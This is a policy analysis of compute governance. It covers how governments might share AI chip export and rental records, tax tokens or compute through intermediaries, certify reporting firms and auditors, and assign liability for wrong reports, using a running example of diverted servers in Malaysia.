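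Adding a secret key to the calculation stops outsiders from guessing, but the governments matching the records need the key, so they can still guess each other's entries. It is better to hash something nobody can guess, such as a long random number that the factory assigns to each chip or the seller assigns to each transaction. This only works if the number stays out of other files. Since one wrong digit produces a completely different code, officials would have to ask for the original entry to tell a missing chip from a typing error.

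A custodian could hold the full records, run agreed checks and tell governments only about discrepancies. It would see both the 125 servers sold and the 100 received, and could alert Singapore and Malaysia without showing them anyone's prices. It would also be the most valuable target for hackers, and its host country could order it to disclose the records unless a treaty gave it immunity. Governments would have to trust it to run the checks honestly, so each should be able to test it by submitting records with known errors.

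### Would governments share such data at all?

China's response to the EU's investigations is good evidence that some governments would refuse. The EU wanted records about two companies' subsidies, which are less sensitive than a list of a country's AI chips, and China still forbade anyone to help. Governments also have reason to distrust each other's promises. Richardson and colleagues note that both the United States and China have laws that compel their companies to hand over data stored abroad. A state that wanted to keep its military computing secret would gain little from joining an exchange, and other states might learn only what it was willing to declare.

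But the laws that block direct demands leave room for agreements. Article 48 of the GDPR makes an exception for international agreements, and Article 36 of China's Data Security Law requires Chinese authorities to handle foreign requests under treaties or on the basis of equality and reciprocity. China has exchanged bank-account data under the Common Reporting Standard since 2018. The Bulgarian breach did not end exchange under the standard, because other countries could stop sending data to one country and keep exchanging it with the rest. This evidence may not carry over to compute reporting, because nearly every government wants more tax revenue but not all of them want American export controls to succeed.

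Allies could start by sharing records of hardware exports, which need not name the final user. If Taiwan gave the United States the serial numbers, quantities and delivery dates of exported servers, BIS would know which 1,000 chips to look for even if Singapore and Malaysia shared nothing. It could then make location checks a condition of the licence. Rental reports would be harder to agree on because they name customers and because the data centre in the example is in Malaysia, which is not a US treaty ally. Malaysia might still agree to check who owns each customer itself and tell Washington only when it found a restricted owner, especially if refusing meant slower approval of its next order of chips.

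## Could the same intermediaries collect a tax on compute?

Governments that don't care about American export controls might still want compute records if the records helped them collect tax. A data centre that already reported its rentals could add a tax to each bill and pass the money to the government. Token and compute taxes are mostly still proposals, but in the United States private firms already file and pay sales tax for other companies across many states.

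A data centre that reports the wrong number of chips can send a correction the next day, but if it charges the wrong tax, the government, the seller or the customer loses money. If it goes bankrupt, the tax it has collected may be lost too. The advantage of having it collect the tax is that the government gets its share before anyone can hide it, as it does with wages taxed at source.

### Taxing tokens

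A token is a piece of text, often a short word or part of a longer one, that a language model reads or writes as one unit. AI companies commonly charge by the token. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose a surcharge on these sales, partly because they expect automation to shrink revenue from taxes on labour. At a rate of 10%, an AI company that billed a user $1 would owe ten cents to the user's country. Sales to other businesses would be exempt, as would AI companies with revenue below some threshold.

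The compute provider would collect the tax, because it runs the model on the AI company's behalf and keeps its own logs. It would check the AI company's token count in up to three stages:

1. **Black-box audit.** The provider compares the declared count with its own logs, without looking inside the model.
2. **Norm tax.** If that fails, the provider charges for the average use of that type of model, an idea borrowed from Norway. If a typical answer took 1,000 tokens and the company declared 600, it would pay for 1,000.
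3. **White-box audit.** If the norm fails too, outside auditors examine how the model generated the text.

Irwin and colleagues concede that nobody has yet made the first two stages work, so every audit would have to be white-box, which they want to keep as a last resort. Counting tokens from outside the company is hard because the same sentence can be split into tokens in several valid ways, the company can secretly substitute a cheaper model, and some models write long chains of reasoning that the user never sees.

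Counting tokens may matter less if the tax is a percentage of the bill, because inspectors can then start from invoices and bank records, as they do for any sales tax. They need to count tokens mainly if they suspect the company of leaving sales off its books.

A tax on FLOP would be easier to check than a tax on tokens, since a provider can estimate total FLOP from the number of chips and how long they ran. Irwin and colleagues object that if a company produced the same 1,000 tokens with half the computation, its tax would halve even though the answer replaced as much human work. They are open to combining the two taxes.

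The provider's logs and bills don't help when a company runs a model on its own chips. The token tax also wouldn't cover the rental in the running example, because the Irish company is training a model and has no answers to sell yet.

### Taxing the data centre

*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) considers taxes on electricity, reserved capacity and AI services, among others. Virginia's lawmakers have approved what appears to be the first US tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use. Utilities already meter electricity, so the total is easy to establish, but it is much harder to determine how much was used for AI. A tax on reserved capacity would encourage operators to keep their demand predictable.

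Whether a government taxes electricity or rent affects how much it raises and what information it collects. At full load, the 125 servers in the running example use about 918,000 kilowatt-hours in 30 days, excluding cooling. A tax of one cent per kilowatt-hour would raise about US$9,200. A 10% sales tax on the month's rent of US$1.8 million would raise US$180,000, and the data centre would have to record the customer and the price to calculate it. The electricity tax would require only a meter reading, so the government would learn nothing from it about who was renting the chips.

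Faivre and Cen warn that companies may move their computing to wherever taxes are lowest, which is easiest for those that rent.

### Is the provider independent?

Irwin and colleagues describe compute providers as independent verifiers, but they would apply the same requirements to a firm that is both the provider and the AI company, such as Google. That firm would be auditing itself. Many other providers have a financial interest in their customers. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic and sell it computing power, and Microsoft has a similar relationship with OpenAI.

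A provider has no reason of its own to understate chip-hours, because it charges for them. It doesn't bill for tokens, so it could overlook a false token count without losing revenue. If it owned 15% of an AI company that evaded $100 million in tax, its share of the saving would be $15 million.

Making the provider pay any missing tax would help in this case. The provider would owe $100 million if the government discovered the scheme, so it would lose money on average once the chance of discovery exceeded 15%. The rule would not deter a combined firm, which would keep the whole $100 million and, at worst, have to pay it later. To deter a combined firm, the government would need to add a fine.

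### Certified service providers in the United States

Most American states charge sales tax, and cities and counties often add their own. Since the Supreme Court's 2018 decision in *South Dakota v. Wayfair*, a state can make a seller collect the tax even if the seller has no premises there. The *Streamlined Sales and Use Tax Agreement* (2016), which states first adopted in 2002, gives member states common definitions and forms. It also lets a seller appoint a certified service provider, an agent that handles all the seller's sales tax except the tax on the seller's own purchases.

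A board run by the member states certifies these firms. An applicant must use certified software and connect it to the seller's system, so that the software calculates the tax at the moment of sale. The applicant must also agree to file returns, pay on time, protect tax data and sign a contract with the states. Each state separately reviews the software to confirm that it applies the tax to the right categories of product.

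The seller registers once for all the states. The provider then files a monthly return in each one, or 288 a year for a seller registered in 24 states. The returns share a common format, so software can fill them in from one set of sales data. The provider also keeps a record of each transaction and handles any audit. The Streamlined Sales Tax Governing Board's *Audit FAQs* say that individual states will not contact sellers.

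States pay for this service when the seller qualifies, usually by letting the provider keep part of the tax. Under the Washington Administrative Code's *WAC 458-20-277*, the provider keeps 5% of the first $500,000 a seller owes the state in a year and 2% of the rest, with a slightly higher rate for very small sellers. A 10% tax on the running example's rental would come to about US$2.2 million a year, and a filing firm paid on the same scale would keep about US$59,000 of it.

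A percentage fee gives the firm a reason to look for taxable sales, which it wouldn't have if its client paid it. However, the fee doesn't encourage the firm to ask about an untaxed rental, even if an export official would want to know about it.

The Streamlined Sales Tax Governing Board's *Remote Sellers* counted 34,366 active registrations at the end of May 2026. Roughly 10,000 registered businesses, or 29.4%, used a certified provider. The Streamlined Sales Tax Governing Board (2025) listed only six providers, and one, Exactor, does not currently offer the free service, according to the Board's *Certified Providers*. Each state therefore has very few firms to supervise, but the failure of one could disrupt thousands of sellers. A seller whose provider stops work stays registered and must file for itself or find another provider.

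The agreement and Washington's rule divide liability as follows.

| What goes wrong | Who is liable |
|---|---|
| The provider collects the tax but doesn't pay it over | The provider. If it still hasn't paid ten business days after a notice, it also owes penalties and interest and loses its fee on that tax |
| The seller doesn't pass the tax to the provider | Not the provider, if it files the return and tells the state within ten business days |
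| The seller misdescribes its products or commits fraud | The seller |
| The provider puts a product in the wrong category | The provider |
| The state publishes a wrong rate or approves software that treats a category wrongly | Neither the provider nor the seller, so the state loses the money |

Michigan's *MCL 205.825* likewise makes the provider liable unless the seller made a material misrepresentation or committed fraud. If Malaysia adopted these rules, a data centre that told its filing firm a taxable rental was exempt would owe the tax itself. The firm would owe it if the data centre described the rental correctly and the firm misclassified it.

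Online marketplaces have a heavier duty than these agents. Most US states with marketplace laws treat the marketplace as the retailer, so it takes over the seller's rights and obligations, according to the Multistate Tax Commission's *Wayfair and Marketplace White Paper* (2021). Many countries also make platforms collect value-added tax on digital services that foreign companies sell through them. This approach would suit marketplaces for spare chips, but it would not cover a rental that two companies arranged directly.

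### Which country may tax the rental?

Malaysia could claim the tax because the chips are there, and Ireland could claim it because the customer is there. If each country has a 10% tax and chooses one of these two rules, there are four possible results for a month's rent of US$1.8 million.

| Malaysia taxes by | Ireland taxes by | Malaysia gets | Ireland gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centre's location | Data centre's location | US$180,000 | Nothing |
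| Customer's location | Customer's location | Nothing | US$180,000 |
| Data centre's location | Customer's location | US$180,000 | US$180,000 |
| Customer's location | Data centre's location | Nothing | Nothing |

In the third case, the Irish company pays tax twice, although both countries have applied their own laws correctly. One country could give credit for tax paid to the other, but they would have to agree on which one gives it. In the fourth case, nobody pays tax, and a filing firm that followed both laws would collect nothing. Malaysia could prevent this by taxing any rental that Ireland did not confirm it had taxed.

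The IMF working paper *Taxing Cross-Border Services* (Hebous, Crowley and colleagues, 2026) favours taxing services where customers use them. Countries would then have less reason to compete for data centres by cutting the tax, but customers would have more reason to misstate their location. The Irish company, for example, could sign the contract through a subsidiary in a country with no such tax and keep using the same servers.

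Even an honest customer's location can be unclear. The Streamlined agreement taxes most sales where the buyer receives the product. If the seller doesn't know where that is, it uses an address from its records or, failing that, one obtained during the sale, such as the address on the buyer's payment card. If it has neither, it uses the place from which it provided the service. The data centre has an Irish address on file, so under this rule Ireland would normally tax the sale. But if the engineers who received the results worked at the parent's headquarters, the parent's country could claim the tax as well.

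Under ordinary value-added tax, the data centre might not collect anything. Hebous and colleagues describe the "reverse charge", under which a business customer reports the tax on an imported service to its own government. The Irish company would report the tax but could normally deduct the same amount, so Ireland would have a record of the purchase but little or no revenue. A special compute tax would raise more only if businesses could not deduct it.

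### Where the American model stops fitting

The Streamlined states agreed on definitions before they used software to apply them. Digital services have been harder to define. The Multistate Tax Commission (2026) began a project on taxing digital products in 2021 and was still circulating a draft in July 2026. Countries that wanted to tax AI computing would also have to distinguish it from ordinary cloud services, which often run in the same buildings.

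The members also have unusually close ties, since they share a currency, a federal government and a supreme court. Even so, the Streamlined Sales Tax Governing Board's *Public Notice* (August 2026) lists only 23 full members, and California, Florida and New York are not among them. Bloomberg Tax's *Nebraska Falls Back in Compliance With Sales Tax Uniformity Pact* (2025) explains that membership is not legally binding and that the board can expel a state that breaks the rules but cannot fine it. In February 2026 the board invited comments on sanctions against Georgia and Ohio after finding that neither was in substantial compliance. Both were still full members in August. Expulsion would be an even weaker threat to a country that had joined a compute tax reluctantly.

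Sales tax also requires far less information about the customer. With few exceptions, a certified provider must operate without keeping buyers' identities. The Streamlined Sales Tax Governing Board's *Governing Board Rules* (2023) also forbid states from requiring the provider to verify the number a buyer gives to claim an exemption. These rules protect shoppers and keep costs down. Under the same rules for compute, a filing firm could pay the right tax on the Irish company's rental without finding out who owned the company.

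## How should intermediaries be certified?

A public authority certifies a company by allowing it to report, test or audit under set conditions, and can withdraw that permission. No government certifies companies to report compute transactions, but the United States approves chip designers, packaging firms and data centres for export purposes. Since January 2026 it has also relied on private laboratories to test chips bound for China. None of these arrangements deals well with auditors who depend on the companies they audit, although an experiment with pollution auditors in India found a way to reduce that problem.

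### What a certificate has to establish

Certification requirements depend on the intermediary's role. The data centre in the running example can't be independent of its own rental, so an authority that certifies it to report can require only good records and secure systems. An auditor who checks the data centre must be independent of it. A filing firm has no stake in the rental, but its clients can take their business elsewhere.

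| Requirement | How an authority could test it | Closest US precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Ask the applicant to find errors planted in sample records | Laboratories must be able to measure a chip's speed and memory |
| Secure systems | Hire outsiders to try to break in | Data centres submit cybersecurity and access plans |
| Independence | Read its accounts and contracts for stakes in the companies it checks | Laboratories may earn only their testing fee |
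| Ownership | Trace every owner up to the ultimate parent | Designers with a parent in an embargoed country can't win approval |
| Solvency | Review its accounts and require a bond | Not among the criteria for designers, packagers or laboratories |
| Access to records | Visit, and obtain a written right to return | Data centres are asked to accept on-site checks |

For the competence test, the authority could ask an applicant to check 200 invented transactions. One might list a PCIe H100 as the faster SXM version, and another might repeat a serial number from an earlier sale. In a third, the customer's only shareholder might have the same two directors as the customer. A firm that forwards its clients' entries without checking them would miss all three problems.

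A filing firm's solvency matters even if it never makes a mistake, because if it closes in the middle of a reporting period, its clients have nobody to file for them. A bond could pay for moving the firm's files to another firm.

### Applying to become a validated data centre

The most demanding US application is for data centres that want to receive chips without a separate licence for each order. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Expanding Validated End-User Program to Include AI Data Centers* describes the procedure BIS introduced in October 2024. The Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State decide each case. They can ask for details of the applicant's current and potential customers, its dealings with companies on US restricted lists, its network design, its suppliers, and its rules on which employees may enter the building or log in to the machines.

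The host government must also assure the United States that the technology will be safe. For the data centre in the running example, Malaysia would have to vouch for a private company's handling of American chips. This gives the host government a say and a reason to examine the company itself, but a well-run operator could be denied certification because its government didn't want to give that assurance.

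A successful applicant receives a letter that lists what it may import and on what conditions. The letter might require new locks, bar certain people from access or cap the computing power available to countries of concern. The operator may move chips only to another of its own approved sites. Every six months it sends BIS a report listing its inventory, when each item arrived and who received it, along with its customers and how much each uses the chips. Anyone who re-exports chips to the data centre also reports twice a year, so BIS can compare the two accounts.

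This is the closest thing in US law to the full record of a rental, but it comes from the operator and goes to only one government. The AI Diffusion Rule, now withdrawn, would have added minimum security requirements for these data centres from January 2026, according to Hogan Lovells.

### Approved designers and packagers

CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* connects BIS's January 2025 foundry rule with the discovery that TSMC chips had reached Huawei through intermediaries. The rule requires foundries to presume that any processor made with a 16- or 14-nanometre process, or a finer one, is a restricted AI chip, whatever the customer says about it.

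A foundry can overcome the presumption if BIS has approved or provisionally authorised the designer, if the foundry packages the chip itself and attests that it contains fewer than 30 billion transistors (an H100 has 80 billion), or if a packaging firm on BIS's approved list gives the same attestation. From 2027 the limit rises to 35 billion for chips without high-bandwidth memory. BIS chose manufacturing process and transistor count as criteria because the companies handling the chip can check them, whereas a foundry cannot easily verify a designer's claim about performance.

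BIS (2025) filled the first lists itself, with 33 designers and 24 packaging firms. It vetted the packagers, including TSMC, using public sources and other information available to the government. TSMC's inclusion is defensible, since a packager attests to the chip in front of it and TSMC can certainly count transistors. But the approval is little evidence of whether TSMC can recognize a front company.

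Companies that apply later must describe their owners and record-keeping. Officials consider their compliance history, whether a site visit is needed and how good their home country's export controls are. A refusal doesn't trigger a new licence requirement or prevent a company from applying again, so an honest company risks little by applying.

Designers from Taiwan and a group of countries that BIS considers low-risk can work temporarily as "authorised" designers before BIS approves them. They give their details to the foundry, which sends BIS a report within about a month of the end of each quarter. The report includes the quantity of each chip sold and a vetting form with questions such as whether a freight forwarder is listed as the final destination or whether anyone seems to be overpaying. If the answer to such a question is yes, the foundry has to investigate before it goes ahead.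 Because there are few foundries and many designers, BIS needs to deal with only a handful of reporting companies.

BIS originally gave authorised designers until 13 April 2026 to apply for full approval. Its *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the deadline to 31 December, partly to give the agency longer to process applications. A designer that applies keeps its temporary status for 180 days from the application. One that applies on the last day will therefore lose that status on 29 June 2027 if BIS hasn't decided by then, even if BIS alone caused the delay.

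The November 2026 rule narrowed the arrangement. 이 (2026), in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, reports that BIS no longer accepts attestations from foundries or packagers for designers that are located in a country of concern or one of the five higher-risk countries, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered there. They now need to qualify as designers. The aim is to stop Chinese-backed front companies in South-East Asia from dividing a design into pieces that each fall below the limit. Honest attestation doesn't prevent this, because a packager can correctly attest to each of two 25-billion-transistor chips split from one design.

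Six of the 24 approved packagers are Korean, and 이 expects them to suffer. They remain approved, but BIS no longer accepts their attestations for these clients. The small designers that had relied most on the attestations also lose out. Some are presumably genuine but must now go through the slow approval process.

An authority might similarly certify a filing firm to report the serial numbers and deliveries of compute hardware, but refuse to rely on its statements about who owns a customer in a high-risk country.

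### Laboratories for sales to China

BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) offers exporters selling chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China a case-by-case review instead of a likely refusal if an outside laboratory tests each shipment. The exporter can name any laboratory that meets the published criteria, and BIS doesn't approve it in advance. The laboratory must be headquartered in the United States, do the testing there and be free of control from an embargoed country or Macau. It can't own part of any company in the deal or gain anything from the export except its fee.

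The laboratory chooses a sample from each batch and confirms that the chips are no more powerful than the licence application claims. It measures total processing performance, memory bandwidth, the speed of connections to other chips, and the capacity of the memory packaged with the processor. Since the laboratory picks the sample, the exporter can't choose slower chips for testing.

An outside expert verifies the chips, which are fairly easy to measure, but BIS requires much weaker evidence about who will use them. The Chinese buyer describes its own customer checks, and the exporter passes the description on. BIS also has to rely mostly on interested parties for the names of remote users, because the list the exporter must submit comes from the buyer or someone else in the deal. BIS promises to confirm relevant parts of the application routinely, by whatever method it thinks appropriate,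 but no independent firm has to examine the customer checks.

The fee may be the smallest part of the cost. Chips made abroad must enter the United States for the test, and *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) concludes that they would presumably face a 25% tariff. The tariff on a US$31 million shipment would be about US$7.8 million.

### Supervision, suspension and withdrawal

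A certificate describes a company as it was when it applied. Under the foundry rule, an applicant's statements to BIS are treated as continuing, so the company must promptly report any important change. A compute authority would need the same rule, especially for changes in ownership. If a Chinese group bought the filing firm instead of the Irish company, it would acquire the records of every client the firm served.

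The authority could also recheck a random sample of each firm's work. If one record in 20 is wrong, checking 59 records gives a 95% chance of finding at least one mistake. If only one in 100 is wrong, the same chance requires checking about 300. Rechecking can catch typing errors and careless filing, but not a false statement that agrees with all the supporting documents. The authority should therefore occasionally send test customers with hidden owners to see whether the firm asks the right questions.

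BIS has had trouble with its own checks. Commerce OIG (2026), the Commerce Department's inspector general, audited how BIS verifies that exports reach their intended users and aren't diverted to Russia or Belarus. It found weaknesses in how BIS chose shipments to check, recorded and rated the results, and completed enforcement cases. A second audit, Commerce OIG's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026), covered China and Hong Kong. According to Salehi, a former inspector general of the US Export-Import Bank, BIS was not effectively monitoring some of its post-shipment checks there, though BIS accepted the audit's recommendations. An agency with these difficulties might benefit greatly from private help, but it would also struggle to notice if that help was bad.

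When a certified firm fails to meet its requirements, the authority needs a milder option than expulsion. The foundry rule lets BIS revise, suspend or revoke a listing in whole or in part. For the laboratories, BIS can revoke a qualification at any time and for any reason, and every exporter using that laboratory loses the favourable review until it names another. This protects the government, but a laboratory might hesitate to buy expensive equipment if BIS could end its business without warning. A fairer procedure would give the firm written reasons and a short period to correct ordinary faults, and reserve immediate suspension for suspected fraud or a security breach.

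Losing a certificate must not release anyone from the duty to report. Otherwise, a data centre with something to hide would have a reason to lose its certificate. An operator that loses its certificate should have to pay a certified firm to file its reports. Similarly, BIS requires designers and packagers that ask to leave its lists to keep up their records and reports until it has formally removed them.

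### Private export auditors

*Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement* (Aarne and Grunewald, 2026) proposes that private companies take over much of the checking. Importers of AI chips would have to hire an auditor accredited by the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). The requirement could be a licence condition, or BIS could waive the licence for importers that used an auditor. According to the paper, BIS has one export control officer for all of South-East Asia and Australasia and makes about 1,500 checks a year on goods of every kind.

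Each auditor would submit a plan for BIS to approve, visit sites at random, and report any evidence of a violation. BIS could penalise an auditor that didn't follow its plan. Accounting firms, inspection companies such as SGS and Bureau Veritas, and start-ups could apply. Chip manufacturers could too, though they are an odd choice because they would be checking their own customers.

Before the visit Avellar and Grunewald describe, the data centre would send its inventory, a map of its server racks, its shipping records and the names of the staff receiving the inspectors. On arrival, the inspectors would check the staff's credentials, confirm that the servers worked and look for replaced labels. These steps respond directly to the staged inspection alleged in the Super Micro case. The inspectors would then upload photographs marked with the time and place.

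A guided video tour would be cheaper than a visit. The auditor would tell an employee which rack to open and might ask them to hold up a code, which makes it harder to play a prepared recording. Avellar and Grunewald warn that AI can now generate convincing live video, so they rate this method below a visit. They also propose that accredited auditors, preferably ones who know the local company registers, review exporters' customer checks. However, an exporter could avoid the review by not mentioning a customer that should have triggered it.

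**The arithmetic.** Aarne and Grunewald estimate that 70 inspections a month for every million chips would give a 95% chance of detecting the diversion of a randomly chosen chip within six months. They put the cost at about $2.5 million a year:

70 × 12 = 840 inspections a year

$2,500,000 ÷ 840 ≈ $2,980 per inspection

$2,500,000 ÷ 1,000,000 = $2.50 per chip per year

They describe the cost as about 0.005% of the purchase price, which implies a price of US$50,000 a chip. At the running example's price of about US$31,000, the cost would be 0.008%.

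The 95% is harder to judge because it depends on the sizes of the sites. Suppose auditors make 420 independent visits in six months, choosing each site with probability proportional to the number of chips it holds. A site with c chips out of a million has a chance of 1 − (1 − c/1,000,000)^420 of at least one visit.

| Chips at the site | Average visits a year | Chance of a visit within six months |
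|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.08 | 4% |
| 1,000 | 0.84 | 34% |
| 7,100 | 6 | 95% |
| 100,000 | 84 | Almost 100% |

In this simple model, the estimate is right if the typical chip is at a site with about 7,100 others. The data centre in the running example would have only a one-in-three chance of a visit in six months, and a smuggler could lower that chance further by declaring several small sites. No auditor would visit a giant data centre 84 times a year, so a sensible plan would cap those visits and use the rest for smaller sites.

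NYU's *Trust, But Verify…Therein Lies the Rub* (2024) argues that auditors should concentrate on the companies most likely to divert goods. If a few bad actors are responsible for most diversion, easy scripted audits of every distributor will achieve very little. This is persuasive, provided that auditors still visit some companies at random to check whether those considered safe actually are.

Several other assumptions could fail:

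- **Inspectors notice what is missing.** If they overlooked half of all diversions, the 95% would fall to about 78%.
- **A visit costs about US$3,000.** That might cover a local inspector for a day or two, but perhaps not a specialist who flies in and tests chips cryptographically.
- **Six months is soon enough.** Smuggled chips have reportedly reached buyers within weeks, so an inspection would often discover an empty rack long after the sale.
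- **The declared sites are the right places to look.** Avellar and Grunewald recall that nuclear inspectors, concentrating on individual facilities, missed Iraq's secret weapons programme. An export auditor can find that chips have gone but usually not where they went.

Still, the cost could be several times higher and remain small relative to the price of the chips. If all one million chips were at sites of 1,000 chips each, auditors would need about 500 visits a month to reach 95%. At the same price per visit, the cost would be about US$18 per chip each year, or 0.06% of the chip price in the running example. The shortage of qualified inspectors would probably be a bigger obstacle than the cost.

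BIS would also need staff to oversee the auditors. Aarne and Grunewald estimate, with high uncertainty, that three staff could set up the programme in two to five months and that six to 14 could run it. They note that BIS already does similar work for validated data centres. But if the programme covered five million chips, 14 people would be supervising 4,200 inspections a year, nearly three times as many checks as BIS now makes itself.

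### When the audited company pays

Aarne and Grunewald propose that the importer hire the auditor, while under the January 2026 rule the exporter hires the laboratory. In both cases, an auditor or laboratory that finds a problem may lose a client. Rules against owning shares in the client don't remove this conflict of interest, because it comes from the fee.

The best evidence on how to deal with this comes from Gujarat, a state in western India, which required certain polluting factories to have an annual environmental audit. The factories chose and paid the auditors, who were all officially certified. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment, run with the state regulator, that tested another arrangement on 473 factories.

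For a randomly selected half of the factories, auditors were assigned at random, paid a fixed fee from a central fund, and had some of their measurements repeated by other engineers. In the second year, these auditors were also paid more for accurate readings. The other factories went on choosing and paying their own auditors.

Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the soot and dust in smoke. The repeat measurements found that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, where an auditor inventing a number would put it. Under the new arrangement, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. The factories then cut pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly because the worst polluters improved.

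Some auditing firms worked under both arrangements at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one. They evidently knew how to measure smoke and would have passed a test of competence, and they were already certified.

A compute authority could adopt all of the experiment's changes together. The chip supplier could collect a fixed charge for each chip and pay it into a fund, and the authority would choose the auditor. Repeating a tenth of the 840 inspections would add 84 visits, or about US$250,000 a year, and raise the annual cost per chip from US$2.50 to US$2.75. The owner of the 1,000 chips in the running example would pay US$2,750 a year. Because the experiment introduced the changes together, it can't show whether random assignment would work without the repeat checks, so a government would be unwise to drop the checks to save money.

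The comparison has limits. A chimney stays in place, but an owner could borrow servers for an inspection and return them the next day, so a repeat visit would have to follow quickly and without warning. The sums at stake are also much larger. Random assignment removes an auditor's usual incentive to please clients to keep their business, but the 25 diverted servers in the running example are worth US$6.1 million, so a smuggler could offer a bribe far larger than any audit fee. Using two inspectors from different firms would make bribery harder.

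### Whose certificate counts abroad?

A filing firm that served everyone in the running example would need the trust of at least five governments: the United States, Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia and Ireland. If each government ran its own certification, it could apply its own standards, but the firm would have to pass five security reviews of the same computers.

Under mutual recognition, one government would certify an intermediary and the others would accept the result. Customs services already do this for companies with good security. The United States has had agreements with the European Union and Taiwan since 2012 and with Singapore since 2014, under which each side gives the other's trusted traders benefits such as fewer inspections. Since Ireland belongs to the European Union, these agreements involve four of the five jurisdictions, all except Malaysia, and a compute scheme could build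 on them.

Firms may seek certification wherever approval is easiest. The European Union had this problem with medical devices, because a certificate from an approved body in one member state lets a manufacturer sell throughout the EU. Poly Implant Prothèse, a French company, sold breast implants filled with industrial silicone while holding a certificate from TÜV Rheinland in Germany. The company knew when the inspectors were coming and hid the evidence. French officials uncovered the fraud in 2010. The EU later required unannounced visits and sent experts from other countries to help assess the certifying bodies. Too few bodies qualified under the stricter rules in time, so in 2023 the EU postponed its deadlines by several years.

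One international certifier would prevent firms from shopping around for the most lenient one, but it would need a treaty and agreement on who is trustworthy. The United States won't accept a laboratory under Chinese control, and China would be equally unlikely to accept an American one. A single certifier's mistakes would also affect every member at once.

Mutual recognition of part of the certificate seems more achievable. Competence, security and solvency mean much the same everywhere, so one government could test for them on behalf of the others, with visiting experts from those countries. National bodies that accredit testing laboratories already assess one another in this way. Each government would still make its own decisions about the firm's ownership and about its own access to records. The filing firm would then have to pass one technical examination and five much shorter national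 reviews, and a government that disliked the firm's owners could refuse it without disputing its competence.

### Too few firms, or too expensive

Strict certification favours large companies because much of its cost is fixed. Suppose secure systems, testing and compliance staff cost a filing firm US$200,000 a year. It could recover that by charging each client US$200 if it had 1,000 clients, but would have to charge US$20,000 if it had only ten. The market could become as concentrated as sales tax filing in America, where six providers file for thousands of sellers.

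A large auditor earning US$12.5 million a year from five million chips would be foolish to risk its accreditation for one client, whereas a small auditor with a single big client might take the chance. But the regulator can't easily suspend a firm that does most of the inspections. Random assignment also offers little protection if there are only two auditors, since a data centre could get to know both. The authority could limit each firm to perhaps a third of all inspections and require every firm to keep its files in a common format, so that another could take over its clients within days.

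A security review designed for a cloud provider could cost a small reseller more than its profit on several servers. Honest resellers might leave the trade as a result, while dishonest ones carried on without a certificate. It would be better to let small resellers report without certification as long as they file through a certified firm, and to spend public money on inspecting them. The central fund should pay for these inspections because even a full inspection at US$3,000, about 1.2% of the price of a US$245,000 server, could take a large share of the margin of a reseller that handled one server a year.

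## Who should be liable when a report is wrong?

A data centre that reports 100 servers instead of 125 may have mistyped the number, installed faulty software or helped to steal the other 25. The law has to decide which of these to punish, and whom. An intermediary can profit from not asking questions if liability is too light, while liability that is too heavy leads honest companies to file needless reports in bulk or turn away customers who look risky. Governments have little experience of penalising wrong compute reports, but banks, brokers and freight forwarders have faced both problems.

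### Six sources of error and four standards

Under the most lenient standard, an intermediary pays only if it knew its report was false. Under a negligence standard, it pays if the government shows that the intermediary was less careful than a reasonable company would have been. Under strict liability, it pays for every error, however careful it was. Strict liability with a due-care defence lets the intermediary avoid paying if it can prove it was careful.

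The table applies these standards to the data centre in the running example.

| Source of the error | Liable only if it knew | Liable if negligent | Liable for every error | Liable unless it proves due care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The customer lies about its parent | No | Only if a normal check would have found the parent | Yes | Not if its files show a proper check |
| Staff carelessly enter 100 for 125 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
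| Software enters the wrong chip model | Not until it notices | Only if it failed to test the software | Yes | Not if it kept adequate test results |
| The rule is unclear | No | Not if its reading was reasonable | Yes, if officials later read the rule differently | Not if it recorded its reasons or asked for advice |
| A government list omits the parent | No | Not unless the mistake was obvious | Yes, unless the law makes an exception | Not if it kept a copy of the list |
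| The data centre commits fraud | Yes, if the government can prove it | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The standards differ most when a customer lies. If the data centre is liable only for errors it knew about, it is safest if it never checks who owns the Irish company. If it is liable for every error, it could hire investigators, find nothing and still be fined.

Negligence and the due-care defence cover almost the same conduct, but the defence requires the data centre, rather than the regulator, to produce the evidence. This matters a great deal in cross-border reporting, because the evidence is in the data centre's files in Malaysia, which a BIS officer has no right to search. A data centre that must prove its own care has a reason to keep those files and hand them over.

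Data centres should not be liable for some errors. If BIS hasn't made clear whether two Chinese-owned tenants count together towards the threshold, fining an operator for guessing wrong won't help the next one guess correctly. Whoever could have tested the software should be liable for its faults, and that may be the filing firm. American sales-tax providers already pay for their own classification mistakes but not for those a state makes.

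### When to punish someone who didn't do it

In *Gatekeepers*, Kraakman (1986) asked when the law should punish people who might have prevented misconduct but were not its main perpetrators or beneficiaries. He used the term "gatekeeper liability" for penalties on private parties who can disrupt misconduct by refusing to cooperate, as an accountant can by refusing to approve false accounts. In his view, this liability makes sense if penalties on the wrongdoers don't deter enough, the gatekeepers have too little reason to act on their own, they can reliably stop the misconduct, and the law can get them to detect it at a reasonable cost.

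Chip diversion clearly meets the first condition, since many smugglers are beyond the reach of American courts. It meets the reliability condition less well, because a distributor that refuses a suspicious buyer may only send that buyer to a less careful reseller. The cost of detection depends on what is being checked. Reading serial numbers is cheap, but tracing a hidden owner through several countries is expensive.

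Kraakman also distinguished gatekeepers, who can block a deal, from whistleblowers, who can only report it to the authorities. The data centre is both, because it can refuse the rental as well as report it. A filing firm can usually only report, so his argument supports making it liable for its own mistakes more than for its clients' misconduct.

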